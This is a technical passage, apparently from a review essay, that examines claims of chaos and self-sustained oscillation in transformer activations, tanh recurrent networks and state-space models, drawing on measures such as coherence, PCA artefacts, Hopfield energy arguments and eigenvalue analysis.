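The first phase is effectively a test with fixed text, because both runs process the same generated tokens. The disturbance can persist during this phase without circulating activity, because the altered embeddings change the prompt's keys and values, which stay in the cache, where every later token can attend to them.

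Jaca and colleagues then restricted attention to the last w tokens. With w = 1, no information could pass between tokens, and the runs did not separate. With very small windows, the runs separated almost immediately. With intermediate windows, they never separated, because identical tokens filled the window and pushed out the altered prompt before the disturbance had changed any token choice. With large windows, they separated after a delay.

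The limit on depth sharpens this result. Within a window of w tokens, information can travel at most w − 1 tokens per layer, so in a 28-layer model it can reach at most 28(w − 1) tokens beyond the prompt, or 420 tokens for a window of 16. If the two texts are still identical after that, the activations must be identical too. The disturbance can therefore persist only where the altered prompt is still readable or the texts already differ.

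### Why the word "chaos" is disputed

Jaca and colleagues interpret their measurements as signs of deterministic chaos. In a chaotic system, the distance between two neighbouring states grows, while it is still small, roughly as

d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(λt)

with a positive λ, the Lyapunov exponent. They tried to estimate λ from the runs, but the exponential curves generally fitted poorly, since the distance did not grow smoothly and then jumped. They therefore also used a different measure, the number of tokens before the first difference.

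A jump of this kind can happen without chaos. For example, a program could print one story if its input is above 0.5 and another if it is below. It would print entirely different texts for 0.4999 and 0.5001 without ever enlarging the difference step by step. Under greedy decoding, a language model has such a threshold at every token, at the point where the two most probable candidates swap rank.

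The two explanations predict different relationships between the size of the disturbance and the waiting time. Suppose the disturbance stays the same size and flips a token whenever the gap between the two best candidates is small enough. If this happens at a fraction p of the tokens, the runs separate after 1/p tokens on average. Halving the disturbance roughly halves p and so roughly doubles the waiting time, say from 500 tokens to 1,000. If the disturbance instead grew exponentially at rate λ per token, halving its initial size would add only ln 2/λ tokens to the wait, however long the wait had been. Measuring the waiting time for disturbances of many sizes would help decide between the two explanations.

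Jaca and colleagues also computed how individual parts of the network respond to small disturbances, and found that attention and feedforward blocks can enlarge them while normalisation counteracts the growth. Across a whole forward pass, a disturbance grew in the first few layers, stayed roughly level in the middle and shrank in the last layers. The growth within a pass does not compound from token to token as it does in a chaotic system, because the next pass starts from the embedding of the chosen token, which is identical with and without the disturbance until the two runs choose different tokens.

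Jaca and colleagues' second argument uses recurrence plots, which mark a point (i, j) if the states at times i and j are close. A steady oscillation produces long, unbroken diagonal lines, one period apart. They found mostly scattered points in the first layer and many short diagonals in the last. They compare these diagonals with those of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos.

Short diagonals mean that two stretches of the recording stay similar for a while and then diverge, which also happens when a text returns to a phrase or topic. The number of marks is uninformative because Jaca and colleagues set the threshold so that a fixed share of all pairs, 3 or 5 per cent, counted as close. Some plots contained regular grids, but these appeared where the model was writing numbered suggestions or repeating a template, so the text explains the regularity.

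The plots also show square blocks along the main diagonal, where the state stays in one region before moving abruptly to another, often at a change of subject. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) uses a similar idea in a statistical model, where the activations at the ends of sentences follow one of several persistent regimes. An ordinary transformer can show this kind of persistence because it can infer the current regime from the text at every step.

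The third argument concerns the correlation dimension of a path, which is estimated by counting the pairs of states closer together than ε. If the count grows like ε^D for small ε, the dimension is D. A closed curve has dimension 1, and chaotic attractors typically have a dimension that is not a whole number. States from the first layer behaved like random vectors, while those from the last layer had a dimension far below 1,536, the number of values in each state. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted this pattern in the last layer.

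Jaca and colleagues treat the dimension as an indicator of structure, since its value depended on how they measured distance. A low dimension is compatible with chaos, but randomness can produce one too. For example, the path of a random walk through a space of many dimensions has dimension 2.

None of this shows the activations oscillating by themselves. The recordings contain no long diagonals except where the text is repetitive, and the disturbance stays small until a different token enters the text. The result is better described as sensitivity to small changes than as chaos, because the fits do not show the growth that chaos requires.

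### The claim of a universal oscillation

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) makes a more direct claim, describing reasoning in transformers as "inherently oscillatory". Anderson recorded more than 25,000 chains of thought from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on legal, scientific, mathematical and programming tasks. The evidence is a measure called coherence, which was between −0.42 and −0.40 for every combination of model and subject.

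Coherence measures whether the hidden state keeps moving in the same direction. If h_t is the final-layer vector at token t, the displacement to the next token is v_t = h_{t+1} − h_t. Coherence is the average cosine of the angle between successive displacements v_t and v_{t+1}. It is +1 for straight-line motion and −1 for motion that exactly reverses at every step. Anderson describes 0 as a random walk and interprets −0.4 as a zigzag.

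A random walk is the wrong baseline for this purpose. In a random walk the displacements are independent of each other. If the states themselves are independent, successive displacements must point in partly opposite directions, because they share a state. Take three independent points a, b and c from the same distribution, with total variance σ². The displacements are b − a and c − b. The point b enters the first with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so their average inner product is −σ². The average squared length of each is 2σ². In a space of many dimensions with comparable spread, the cosine is therefore close to

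−σ²/2σ² = −0.5

Points drawn at random, with no dynamics at all, would thus look more "oscillatory" than Llama.

A small correlation between neighbouring states is enough to move the value from −0.5 to −0.4. Let r₁ be the correlation between the vectors of adjacent tokens, after subtracting the average vector, and r₂ the correlation between vectors two tokens apart. In many dimensions, the coherence is then approximately

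C = −(1 − 2r₁ + r₂) / (2(1 − r₁))

If the correlation fades by the same factor at each step, r₂ equals r₁² and the formula reduces to −(1 − r₁)/2. A correlation of 0.2 gives exactly −0.4. The formula also shows how poorly coherence detects oscillation:

| Path of the state | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Steady rotation by 30 degrees per step | +0.87 |
| Random walk | 0 |
| Noise with a fading correlation of 0.2 | −0.4 |
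| Independent random points | −0.5 |
| Exact alternation between two points | −1 |

A smooth 12-step cycle has strongly positive coherence because its direction changes only slightly from one step to the next. A steady rotation would produce a coherence of −0.4 only if it turned about 114 degrees per token, completing a cycle roughly every three tokens. Coherence alone cannot distinguish such a rotation from weakly correlated noise.

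Anderson suggests that the value reflects attention and feedforward layers pushing the state in opposite directions. But the recordings contain only the final layer's state for each token, and by then attention and feedforward layers have alternated 32 times in the smaller model and 80 times in the larger one. Alternation within a forward pass gives no reason to expect the state to reverse from one token to the next.

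A simpler explanation is that neighbouring vectors are nearly unrelated, because the final-layer vector largely determines the next-token prediction, and that prediction usually changes considerably from one token to the next. Nearly unrelated vectors with a little shared context would give a value near −0.4 in any subject and at either size. Shuffling the states within each recording would provide the missing baseline, since it changes only their order.

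The same baseline applies to continuous thoughts. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, computed the cosines between successive displacements for Coconut and CODI on 8,792 mathematics problems. Most were negative, which they describe as reversals of direction. Unrelated vectors would also give negative cosines, and the six vectors for each problem yield only four cosines.

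Duraipandian and colleagues also classify CODI as a stable attractor and Coconut as an unstable, expanding system. Their main measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the lengths of successive displacements. They call it Lyapunov sensitivity, but it uses only one path, so it doesn't measure whether neighbouring paths converge or separate, as a Lyapunov exponent does. A state moving at constant speed around an attracting limit cycle would score 0, which is neutral rather than stable.

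### Waves from principal component analysis

Plots can suggest oscillation as easily as single numbers can. Duraipandian and colleagues plotted the same six CODI vectors in several ways. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, put the early steps in one group and the late steps in another, as if the state had moved from one group to the other once. UMAP, a nonlinear method, put the two middle steps in one group and the first and last steps in the other, as if the state had moved to the other group and returned.

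Principal component analysis can also produce waves from data that contain none. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a demonstration of this by Shinn, who calls the waves phantom oscillations. They arise when signals change smoothly, or when many signals have the same shape but start at slightly different times.

The reason lies in the covariance matrix, whose entry for times i and j measures how similarly the signals behave at those two times. Suppose this similarity depends only on the time between them, so that the entry is K(i − j), and ignore the ends of the recording. Multiplying the matrix by a cosine wave gives

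Σ_j K(i − j) cos(ωj) = k(ω) cos(ωi)

where k(ω) is a number that depends on the frequency. The wave comes out with the same shape, so it is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the eigenvectors are the principal components. This holds for any symmetric K, whether or not a single signal oscillates. Smoothness determines the order, because it gives slow waves the largest eigenvalues. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar link to Fourier waves for physical systems that look the same from every site of a lattice.

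A long random walk in many dimensions is an extreme case. Its first principal component, plotted against time, is close to half a cosine wave and accounts for about 61 per cent of the variance. The second is close to a full wave and accounts for another 15 per cent. The two trace a smooth arc when plotted against each other, and later pairs trace curves that cross themselves. A reader who saw only the plot of the first two components, which together explain 76 per cent of the variance, could easily mistake the walk for an orderly process.

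*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of shifted signals. Every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped bump z(t), but neuron i has its own strength a_i and a small time shift τ_i. Its response is approximately

a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

The first component has the shape of the bump. The second resembles the bump's slope, z′(t), which is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so it looks like one cycle of a wave even though each neuron has responded only once.

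Methods designed to detect rotation need even more care. Dyer and Kording note that jPCA, a variant of PCA that fits rotating motion to neural recordings, can find rotations that do not exist.

Recordings across layers can show the same artefact. The residual stream changes gradually, and one would expect this smoothness alone to produce the curved path that Fernando and Guitchounts found through its main directions.

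A longer recording helps to distinguish real oscillations from phantom ones. Phantom waves stretch to fit the length of the data, so half a wave over 1,000 tokens becomes half a wave over 2,000. A real 12-token cycle keeps the same period, and it should also be visible in the original activations before any projection.

### Periodic inputs and periodic features

Some real loops in activation space come from the input rather than from an oscillator in the network. Suppose a transformer learns to predict the next value in recorded solutions of the van der Pol equation, a classic example of a system with a limit cycle. With the damping parameter set to 1, one cycle takes about 6.7 units of time, or about 67 tokens if the recording has ten values per unit. As the transformer reads the recording, its activations follow the input's cycle and repeat about every 67 tokens, so principal component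 analysis would correctly show a closed loop.

This motion should stop in a transformer if the input is held constant, except for any variation from the position signal. The original equation, by contrast, keeps oscillating without any varying input.

The transformer can also read its own predictions. If it has learned the equation well, the predictions may approach the cycle from both inside and outside, and return to it after a disturbance. The network and its output then form a self-sustained oscillator together, as they do in a repetition loop. Success at this task therefore would not show that the activations can oscillate by themselves.

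A feature can also be periodic in the quantity it represents. For example, a network might represent a number n by a point on a circle at an angle of 36n degrees, which makes it easy to track the last digit. When the numbers in a text increase by one at each step, the point goes around the circle once every ten numbers. When they decrease by one, the point goes around the other way, and when they change by ten, it does not move.

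## Nonlinear recurrent networks that oscillate by themselves

A recurrent network overwrites its state at every step, so it can carry a rhythm without generated text or a periodic input. In the standard form, the state h is a list of numbers, one per unit, and the update rule is

h′ = tanh(Wh + Ux + b)

Here x is the input, and W, U and b are fixed weights. The function tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. It hardly changes small numbers but shrinks large ones, which is enough to turn a growing rotation into a steady one.

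### Two units and a rotation

In a network of two units with no input and b = 0, a matrix W with the rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1) rotates the state by 26.6 degrees and multiplies its length by 1.118. Multiplying the state (0.1, 0) by W gives (0.1, 0.05), which tanh leaves almost unchanged. The next two states are (0.075, 0.099) and (0.025, 0.136). The length grows from 0.100 to 0.111, 0.124 and 0.138, or by about 11 per cent per step.

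A state that starts far from the origin moves inwards instead. From (1, 1), multiplication gives (0.5, 1.5), and tanh reduces this to (0.46, 0.91). The next states are (0.01, 0.81) and (−0.38, 0.67), so the distance from the origin falls from 1.41 to 1.02, 0.81 and 0.77. Both runs end up on the same closed curve, between about 0.61 and 0.64 from the origin, and go round it about once every 13.5 steps. The curve is not a perfect circle because tanh acts on each coordinate separately.

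*SO(2)-Networks as Neural Oscillators* (Pasemann, Hild and Zahedi) introduced two-unit networks of this kind and named them after the group of rotations in the plane. A single parameter controls the frequency, and the paper suggests using the signals to control the gait of legged robots. *Adaptive Neural Oscillator with Synaptic Plasticity Enabling Fast Resonance Tuning* (Nachstedt, Wörgötter and Manoonpong) writes W as a rotation multiplied by a factor α, and reports an amplitude of about 0.2 for α = 1.01.

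A short calculation gives the same amplitude. For small a, tanh(a) is close to a − a³/3. Averaged over a full turn, the cubic term shortens a state of length ρ by ρ³/4. Multiplication by W first stretches the length r to αr, so

r′ ≈ αr − (αr)³/4

For α slightly above 1, the length stops changing near r = 2√(α − 1), which is 0.2 at α = 1.01. The slope of the rule at that point is 3 − 2α. At α = 1.01 the slope is 0.98, so the length recovers slowly from a disturbance. At α = 1.118, a disturbance halves in two or three steps.

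A nonzero constant input can stop the oscillation. If the first unit receives a steady input of 0.30 and the second −0.20, the network has a fixed point near (0.5, 0.5). The slope of tanh there is 0.75, which reduces the size of the multipliers from 1.118 to 0.84, so small disturbances die out.

*Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) gives the general condition for a cycle to emerge from a fixed point of two tanh units. The determinant of the Jacobian (the product of the two multipliers) has to reach 1 while the trace (their sum) lies between −2 and 2. In the example, the determinant is 1.25 without input and 0.70 with it.

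### Why symmetric weights come to rest

In the two-unit example, the first unit raises the second's activity, while the second lowers the first's. Each unit keeps changing in response to the other, so the state cycles. This cannot happen if the weights are symmetric, meaning that any two units affect each other equally.

The best-known symmetric network is the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which each unit is either 1 or −1 and takes the sign of its weighted input. Its energy is

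E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j

where s_i is the value of unit i and w_ij the weight between units i and j. Suppose that one unit changes and the others stay as they are. If no unit is connected to itself, E changes by −(s_i′ − s_i) times the unit's weighted input. The new value has the same sign as that input, so the energy falls. A network of n units has only 2ⁿ states, so the energy can't fall for ever, and the network comes to rest.

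The argument depends on updating one unit at a time. For example, two units joined by a weight of 1 have an energy of 1 when they start at (1, −1). If the first unit updates alone, it changes to −1, the energy drops to −1 and nothing changes after that. If both update at once, each takes the other's old value, and the network alternates between (−1, 1) and (1, −1) forever. If the two weights have opposite signs, so that the first unit copies the second and the second takes the opposite of the first, simultaneous updates produce a cycle of four states: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1).

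These small cases are typical of larger networks. *On the Convergence Properties of the Hopfield Model* (Bruck, 1990) reviews proofs that simultaneous updating leads to cycles of at most two steps if the weights are symmetric, and to cycles of four steps if they are antisymmetric. For arbitrary weights, cycle length can grow exponentially with the number of units.

The limit of two steps follows from applying the energy argument to two copies of the network that update in turn, each taking input only from the other. This doubled network is symmetric, and no unit takes input from the copy it belongs to, so the energy falls until both copies stop changing. If they settle in different states, the original network alternates between those two states.

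Koiran (1994), in *Dynamics of Discrete Time, Continuous State Hopfield Networks*, proves the same for units with continuous values, under mild conditions. This case is closest to the tanh network. With symmetric weights and simultaneous updates, a tanh network can alternate between two states but cannot sustain a slower oscillation.

Settling may take a very long time, however. *Exponential Transient Classes of Symmetric Neural Networks for Synchronous and Sequential Updating* (Goles and Martinez, 1989) constructs symmetric networks of n units that need at least 2^(n/3) simultaneous updates to settle. With 90 units, that is more than a billion updates. So even a long recording of irregular activity does not show that a network will never settle.

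A sustained rhythm requires strong feedback as well as asymmetry. If the rotation in the two-unit example had a factor of 0.9 instead of 1.118, it would be just as asymmetric, but the oscillation would fade. *Nonlinear dynamics in neuromorphic photonic networks* (2024) describes both requirements in simulated pairs of optical neurons. With symmetric inhibition, the more active neuron suppresses the other and the pair settles. With asymmetric weights, the pair settles if each neuron excites itself weakly, but enters a stable limit cycle if the self-excitation exceeds a certain strength.

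### Rhythms that trained networks sustain

Large networks are unlikely to acquire such a cycle by chance, so one found in a large trained network probably comes from training. *Learning limit cycles via Hebbian synaptic plasticity* (Fournier, Spallanzani and Urbani, 2026) cites a classic result by Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers on very large networks with random connections. These networks either settle at a fixed point or become chaotic, depending on the strength of their connections, and stable cycles do not appear.

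To find out how a trained network produces its rhythm, researchers often use a method that Sussillo and Barak published in 2013. They search for states that the update rule F leaves unchanged by minimising

q(h) = ‖F(h) − h‖²

The fixed point inside a cycle is unstable, so the state moves away from it and running the network would not find it. The method searches for the point and then computes its multipliers. Sussillo and Barak applied the method to networks that had to generate a sine wave at a frequency specified by the input. The input did not supply the wave itself, so the oscillation was self-sustained.

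Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, used the same method on a harder task. They trained 20 networks, each with 100 tanh units, to switch between four frequency bands, ranging from 4–7 to 30–50 cycles per second, where one second is 1,000 steps. A 100-step pulse selects the band, and the network then receives no input for 4,400 steps. Training rewarded only the share of the output's power in the right band, so the networks could produce the rhythm in any way. All 20 learned the task.

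In one of these networks, Yamaguti and Nakamura looked for the fixed points behind the two fastest rhythms. They found a different one for each, and at each of them a single complex pair of multipliers was larger than 1:

| Rhythm | Size of the multipliers | Frequency predicted from their angle | Frequency of the free-running network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta (14–29 cycles per second) | 1.008 | 27.7 | 26.6 |
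| Gamma (30–50 cycles per second) | 1.011 | 34.4 | 32.0 |

For the last column, they started the network at the average activity of each rhythm and ran it for 5,000 steps without input or noise. It completed about 130 cycles of the slower rhythm and 160 of the faster one. The frequencies differ slightly from the predictions because multipliers describe motion close to the fixed point, and the cycle is farther from it.

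So with the same weights and zero input, the network can produce two rhythms, and the earlier pulse determines which. Yamaguti and Nakamura attribute the difference to a shift in the average activity of the units. The shift changes the slope of tanh at each unit, which changes the strength of the feedback, much as the steady input did in the two-unit example.

The rhythms differ in how many units they depend on. Yamaguti and Nakamura let each unit learn its own reaction speed, then froze some units at their average activity. When they froze the fastest 10 per cent, the beta and gamma rhythms disappeared in a typical network. When they froze the slowest 10 per cent, 79 per cent of the beta power and 96 per cent of the gamma power remained. The slowest rhythm, theta, collapsed or weakened severely whichever tenth they froze.

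Networks can also develop cycles when the task does not require them. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* reports on networks that had learned to respond to a timed cue. While the cue was off, some settled into a stable limit cycle. When the cue came on, the state moved to a strongly attracting fixed point. The cycles were prominent only in networks that had first trained on simpler versions of the task. In *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, networks that had to remember a stimulus learned stable fixed points, stable limit cycles or a mixture, depending on the training settings. Networks can evidently hold a memory with or without oscillation.

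### Rhythms locked to a periodic input

*Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles in a working memory task* (Pals, Macke and Barak, 2024) describes a network that has to keep time with an external signal. The network receives a reference oscillation of about eight cycles per second, recorded from rat brains, and a brief pulse that represents one of two stimuli. For the rest of the trial, it has to produce its own wave, which should run nearly in step with the reference if the pulse represented one stimulus and half a cycle later if it represented the other. The network therefore stores which stimulus it received in the timing of its wave relative to the reference.

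The network has 512 tanh units, but Pals and colleagues restricted its weight matrix to rank two. The recurrent connections can therefore move the state only within a plane, and two numbers describe its position in that plane. After training, they replaced the recorded signal with a pure sine wave and sampled the two numbers once per reference cycle. A motion that repeats every reference cycle appears in these samples as a single point.

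They started the network from 16 different states. Within 13 cycles, the snapshots had gathered at two points, one for each memory. The multipliers of the map from one snapshot to the next were smaller than 1 at both points, so both cycles are attracting. While a strong enough stimulus lasts, it removes one of the two cycles, which moves the network to the other.

The reference was running throughout these tests, so they show stable cycles locked to the reference but not that the network would oscillate without it. Pals and colleagues argue that it would, and the structure of the weights supports their argument. They sorted the units into three groups, one of which has no connection to the reference but has the kind of asymmetric weights that generate a rotation. A simplified model with this group as the oscillator and the other two coupling it to the reference reproduced the trained network's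 behaviour.

At some settings, the network also oscillated at two or four times the reference frequency. This is consistent with an internal oscillator, but it is weaker evidence because a nonlinear circuit that only responds to a wave can also produce multiples of the wave's frequency.

Other networks learned the same task without an oscillator. Their units either pass on the reference wave or invert it, and the stimulus determines which units are active. Pals and colleagues analysed one such network with a weight matrix of rank one, which restricts the recurrent motion to a line. Without input, it has three stable fixed points and no cycle. Its output is similar to the first network's, but the reference wave drives its oscillation.

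A network can also receive periodic input that nobody designed to be rhythmic. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to navigate mazes and play simple video games. The game restarted after each attempt, but the network kept its hidden state. Once the network had found a solution, its hidden state traced a closed loop from one attempt to the next. This happened with several architectures and two very different training methods, and the loop re-formed after disturbances to the game or the hidden state.

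They describe the loop as a limit cycle of the network and the game together. Each time the game restarts, the network receives much the same observations, and these drive its state around the loop again. The network on its own is contractive near the loop, meaning that differences between nearby states shrink, so the state should stop moving if an experimenter froze the picture on the screen. The game has the same role as the generated text in a repetition loop.

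Their stability measurements agree with this explanation. They ran pairs of slightly different copies for 1,000 steps and computed the average rate at which the copies separated. The rate was mostly negative, which means the copies usually converged. Two copies of a free-running oscillator that started out of phase would stay out of phase, so their average rate of separation would be close to zero.

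### Rhythms that engineers build in

Some networks oscillate because their designers chose units that oscillate. In the adaptive oscillator of Nachstedt and colleagues, the rotation matrix is built in and the network learns only its angle, which sets the frequency. A third unit compares the oscillation with an outside signal, and a learning rule adjusts the angle until the two match. In one simulation, the frequency changed from 0.04 to 0.02 cycles per step within 15 periods of the signal. The network kept the new frequency after the signal was removed. When the network drove a simulated pendulum, it matched the pendulum's natural frequency within about ten swings.

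*Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (2025) couples oscillating units to a Hopfield network and demonstrates the coupling in toy experiments. The oscillators can supply a low-rank correction to the network's weights, which affects only a few directions of the state. The paper compares this correction with Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, and with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune language models by training small additional matrices. These units oscillate by definition, so their oscillation in the running network is not evidence about what training produces.

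A network of "oscillators" also does not always have activations that oscillate. In *Phasor Neural Networks*, Noest (1987) describes memory networks whose units are arrows of length 1, and notes that groups of biological oscillators could be real systems of this type. If each arrow stands for an oscillator's phase relative to the others, which it can, the arrows may come to rest while the oscillators keep oscillating in step.

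Fournier and colleagues show how a network could acquire a lasting rhythm without a built-in oscillator or a target signal to reproduce. They gave every unit of a chaotic network a periodic input, with the same frequency but a random phase, while a Hebbian rule changed the connections. They then switched off the input and stopped the learning. If the input and the learning had both been strong enough, the network settled into a limit cycle with a period slightly different from that of the input. They observed this in simulations with 1,024 units, and found much the same in a standard random tanh network.

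The Hebbian changes are symmetric, since the product of two units' activities is the same in either order. The energy argument suggests that such changes would not sustain a rotation by themselves. The initial random connections presumably supply the asymmetry, and learning stabilises one of the rhythms they can support.

If learning continues for too long after the input stops, the oscillation dies out. The period also differs a little from one simulated network to another, so when Fournier and colleagues averaged over 1,000 networks, the waves gradually cancelled out. This made the rhythm appear to fade, although every network was still oscillating.

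### Contractive networks and the distant past

Networks that oscillate by themselves may nevertheless be uncommon in practical use. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a recurrent network stable if there is a number λ below 1 such that

‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖

for all inputs x and all pairs of states h and h′. Two copies of the network that receive the same input then always approach each other. A tanh network meets this condition if W stretches no vector, or more precisely if its largest stretching factor is below 1.

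A network that is stable in this sense cannot sustain an oscillation under constant input. The distance between the network's state and that of a copy one step ahead is how far the state moves in one step. This distance shrinks by at least the factor λ at every step, so the motion dies out.

Miller and Hardt prove that such a network needs only its recent inputs. Suppose one erases the state and lets the network rebuild it from the last k inputs, starting from zero. If every input has a size of at most B and the network magnifies differences between inputs by at most L, the rebuilt state is within ε of the true one as long as

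k ≥ ln(LB / ((1 − λ)ε)) / ln(1/λ)

With LB = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 66 steps for λ = 0.9 and 917 for λ = 0.99. A feedforward network with k layers, one for each input, could do the same calculation, so in principle the recurrence is unnecessary.

They then tested whether enforcing the condition hurts performance. They trained simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they retain, on language, music and the labelling of travel requests. None of the networks trained without this constraint met the condition. The simple networks performed about as well with it as without it. Their perplexity in word prediction, a measure of error, fell from 146.7 to 143.5. The constrained LSTMs did equally well on music and nearly as well on travel requests, but their perplexity in word prediction rose from 95.7 to 113.2.

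Miller and Hardt suspect that even this gap is not an inherent result of stability. The unconstrained LSTMs met a weaker version of the condition, which considers only inputs from the data and compares states about 80 to 100 steps apart. Miller adds in *When recurrent models don't need to be recurrent* (2018) that a feedforward model with only 25 words of context had outperformed a large LSTM on a benchmark designed to reward long memory. Miller and Hardt conjecture that feedforward networks can always approximate recurrent networks trained in practice.

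The proof does not cover a network with a self-sustained cycle, because such a network violates the proof's condition even if the cycle is attracting. In the two-unit example, the distance between two states near the origin grows by almost 12 per cent per step. Erasing the state and rebuilding it from any number of zero inputs gives (0, 0), the unstable fixed point, so the approximation does not oscillate.

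A different feedforward network would not solve the problem, because the phase of a cycle can depend on an event arbitrarily long ago. Suppose a brief input moves one copy of the two-unit network half a turn ahead of another. After 1,000 steps without input, the copies are still on opposite sides of the cycle, and at some moments the first unit is near 0.6 in one and −0.6 in the other. A feedforward network that reads the last 1,000 inputs receives only zeros in both cases, so it must give the same output for both, and its error is at least 0.6 for one of them. *Feed-forward approximations to dynamic recurrent network architectures* (2017) also notes that such approximations are inaccurate when the recurrent network oscillates.

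Driven oscillations do not have this problem. A contractive network can follow a periodic input indefinitely, and a feedforward network can imitate that network because the recent inputs reveal the current phase. This would apply to the game-playing networks while their states remain in the contractive region.

The networks of Yamaguti and Nakamura are a counterexample to the literal conjecture, since they too learned by gradient descent. Miller and Hardt expect training to be difficult outside the stable regime because the gradients, which determine how the weights change, can grow without limit. Yamaguti and Nakamura capped the size of the gradients, a common remedy. In their task, a pulse of 100 steps determines the rhythm of the next 4,400. A feedforward network with a window of 1,000 steps could identify the right frequency band at first, but once the pulse had left the window, it could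 not tell which of the four rhythms to continue.

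## State-space models: states that rotate and decay

A tanh network can sustain an oscillation because tanh shrinks large states more than small ones, which fixes the amplitude. State-space models leave tanh out of the state update, which makes them much faster to train but removes this control on amplitude. Several of the largest open language models of 2026 contain state-space layers or close relatives.

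### Why a linear update is fast

The basic rule is

h′ = Ah + Bx

Here h is the state, x is the input, A is the matrix that acts on the old state, and B is the matrix that writes the input into it. The state stays the same size however long the text is. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes an open model in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent. The state of each recurrent layer holds about 553,000 numbers, or 1.1 megabytes. The key–value cache of one Llama 3.1 8B layer reaches that size after 270 tokens.

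Training a tanh network on long sequences is slow because step 1,000 can't begin until step 999 has finished. Linear steps can be merged instead. If one token changes the state from h to A₁h + b₁, and the next token changes it from h to A₂h + b₂, the two together change it to

A₂A₁h + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

Two linear steps combine into one step of the same form, a matrix times the state h plus a vector. A computer can therefore merge the steps for tokens 1 and 2 while it merges those for tokens 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on. *Learning to Dissipate Energy in Oscillatory State-Space Models* (Boyer, Rusch and Rus, 2025) explains that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Ten rounds cover 1,024 tokens. This method does not work for tanh steps, because two of them do not combine into a single tanh step.

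The fixed state also saves time during generation. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mamba-3* that, at 16,384 tokens, their state-space model read and generated text in about a seventh of the time the transformer Llama 3.2 1B needed.

### Decay, alternation and rotation

Under constant input, the eigenvalues of A are the multipliers of the update. In a nonlinear network, multipliers describe only small disturbances near a fixed point, but here they describe disturbances of any size. The table shows one coordinate of the displacement for a state that starts at distance 1 from its fixed point.

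| Eigenvalue | After 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.53 | Decay |
| −0.9 | −0.90 | 0.81 | −0.73 | 0.53 | Fading alternation |
| 0.9(cos 30° ± i sin 30°) | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0 | −0.53 | Fading rotation |

A linear layer can also resonate, which makes it look like an oscillator. If the layer has a pair of eigenvalues with magnitude 0.99 and an angle of 30 degrees, an input that rotates by 30 degrees per token builds up in the state to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, times its size. An input that rotates by 40 degrees per token builds up to only about six times its size. A strong rhythm in the state may therefore come from a faint one in the text. The input still drives this oscillation, which fades once the input stops varying.

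### Why a linear rule has no attracting cycle

Suppose that under constant input the state follows a repeating orbit h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. Let d_t = h_{t+1} − h_t be the step from each state to the next. Subtracting one update from the following one cancels Bx, which leaves d_{t+1} = Ad_t. For any number c, it follows that

A(h_t + cd_t) + Bx = h_{t+1} + cd_{t+1}

So h_t + cd_t obeys the same rule and repeats with the same period. Choosing a small enough c gives a repeating orbit as close to the original as we like. For example, if the state rotates by 30 degrees at each step, c = 0.5 gives a circle with 96.6 per cent of the original radius. If a disturbance moves the state onto one of these other orbits, the state stays there. The original orbit is therefore neither isolated nor attracting, so it is not a limit cycle.

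The state's long-run behaviour depends on the size of the eigenvalues. If all are below 1, every starting state ends at the same fixed point. If one is above 1, almost every state grows without limit, because no tanh bounds it. A complex pair of size exactly 1 keeps the state circling, but rounding errors add up. If they changed the amplitude by a random 0.1 per cent at each step, the amplitude would typically drift by about 10 per cent over 10,000 steps.

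### What tokens, layers and generated text add

In most recent state-space models, A and B depend on the current token, so the state can rotate a lot at one token and stay still at the next. But when the same token repeats, the first layer's coefficients are constant and the argument above applies. Even when the tokens vary, if two copies of a layer start in different states and receive the same inputs, the difference between their states follows d_{t+1} = A(x_t)d_t. The update can shrink this difference, but it cannot drive both copies towards a preferred amplitude.

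A deep stack has the same limitation as a single layer, even though the feedforward layers between its recurrent layers are nonlinear, because information within the stack moves only upwards. If the first layer's eigenvalues are below 1 in size, a repeated token brings its state to rest, and its output becomes constant whatever nonlinear function follows. The second layer then receives a nearly constant input and also comes to rest, and so on to the top. A layer with eigenvalues of size exactly 1 could drive the layers above it indefinitely, but those layers can't correct its amplitude.

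Normalisation can hide the decay. Suppose the input is zero and a state rotates while it shrinks from length 1 to length 0.01. Normalisation rescales it to the same length at each step, so a recording of the normalised state would show a steady oscillation. To find out whether the motion fades, an experimenter has to record the state before normalisation.

Like a transformer, a state-space model takes the tokens it generates as input, which adds another feedback loop. Choosing the most probable token is a nonlinear operation, so the model can fall into self-sustained repetition. Under greedy decoding, a purely recurrent model must eventually repeat itself because its fixed-size state can take only finitely many values, but this guarantee is as useless in practice as the one for a transformer with a fixed window.

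### How rotation left the Mamba family and came back

Lahoti and colleagues describe how successive designs simplified A. S4, an early state-space model from 2022, used complex-valued matrices, which can rotate the state. Mamba replaced them with a list of real numbers, one for each coordinate. Mamba-2 uses a single number for a whole block of the state:

α = e^(ΔA)

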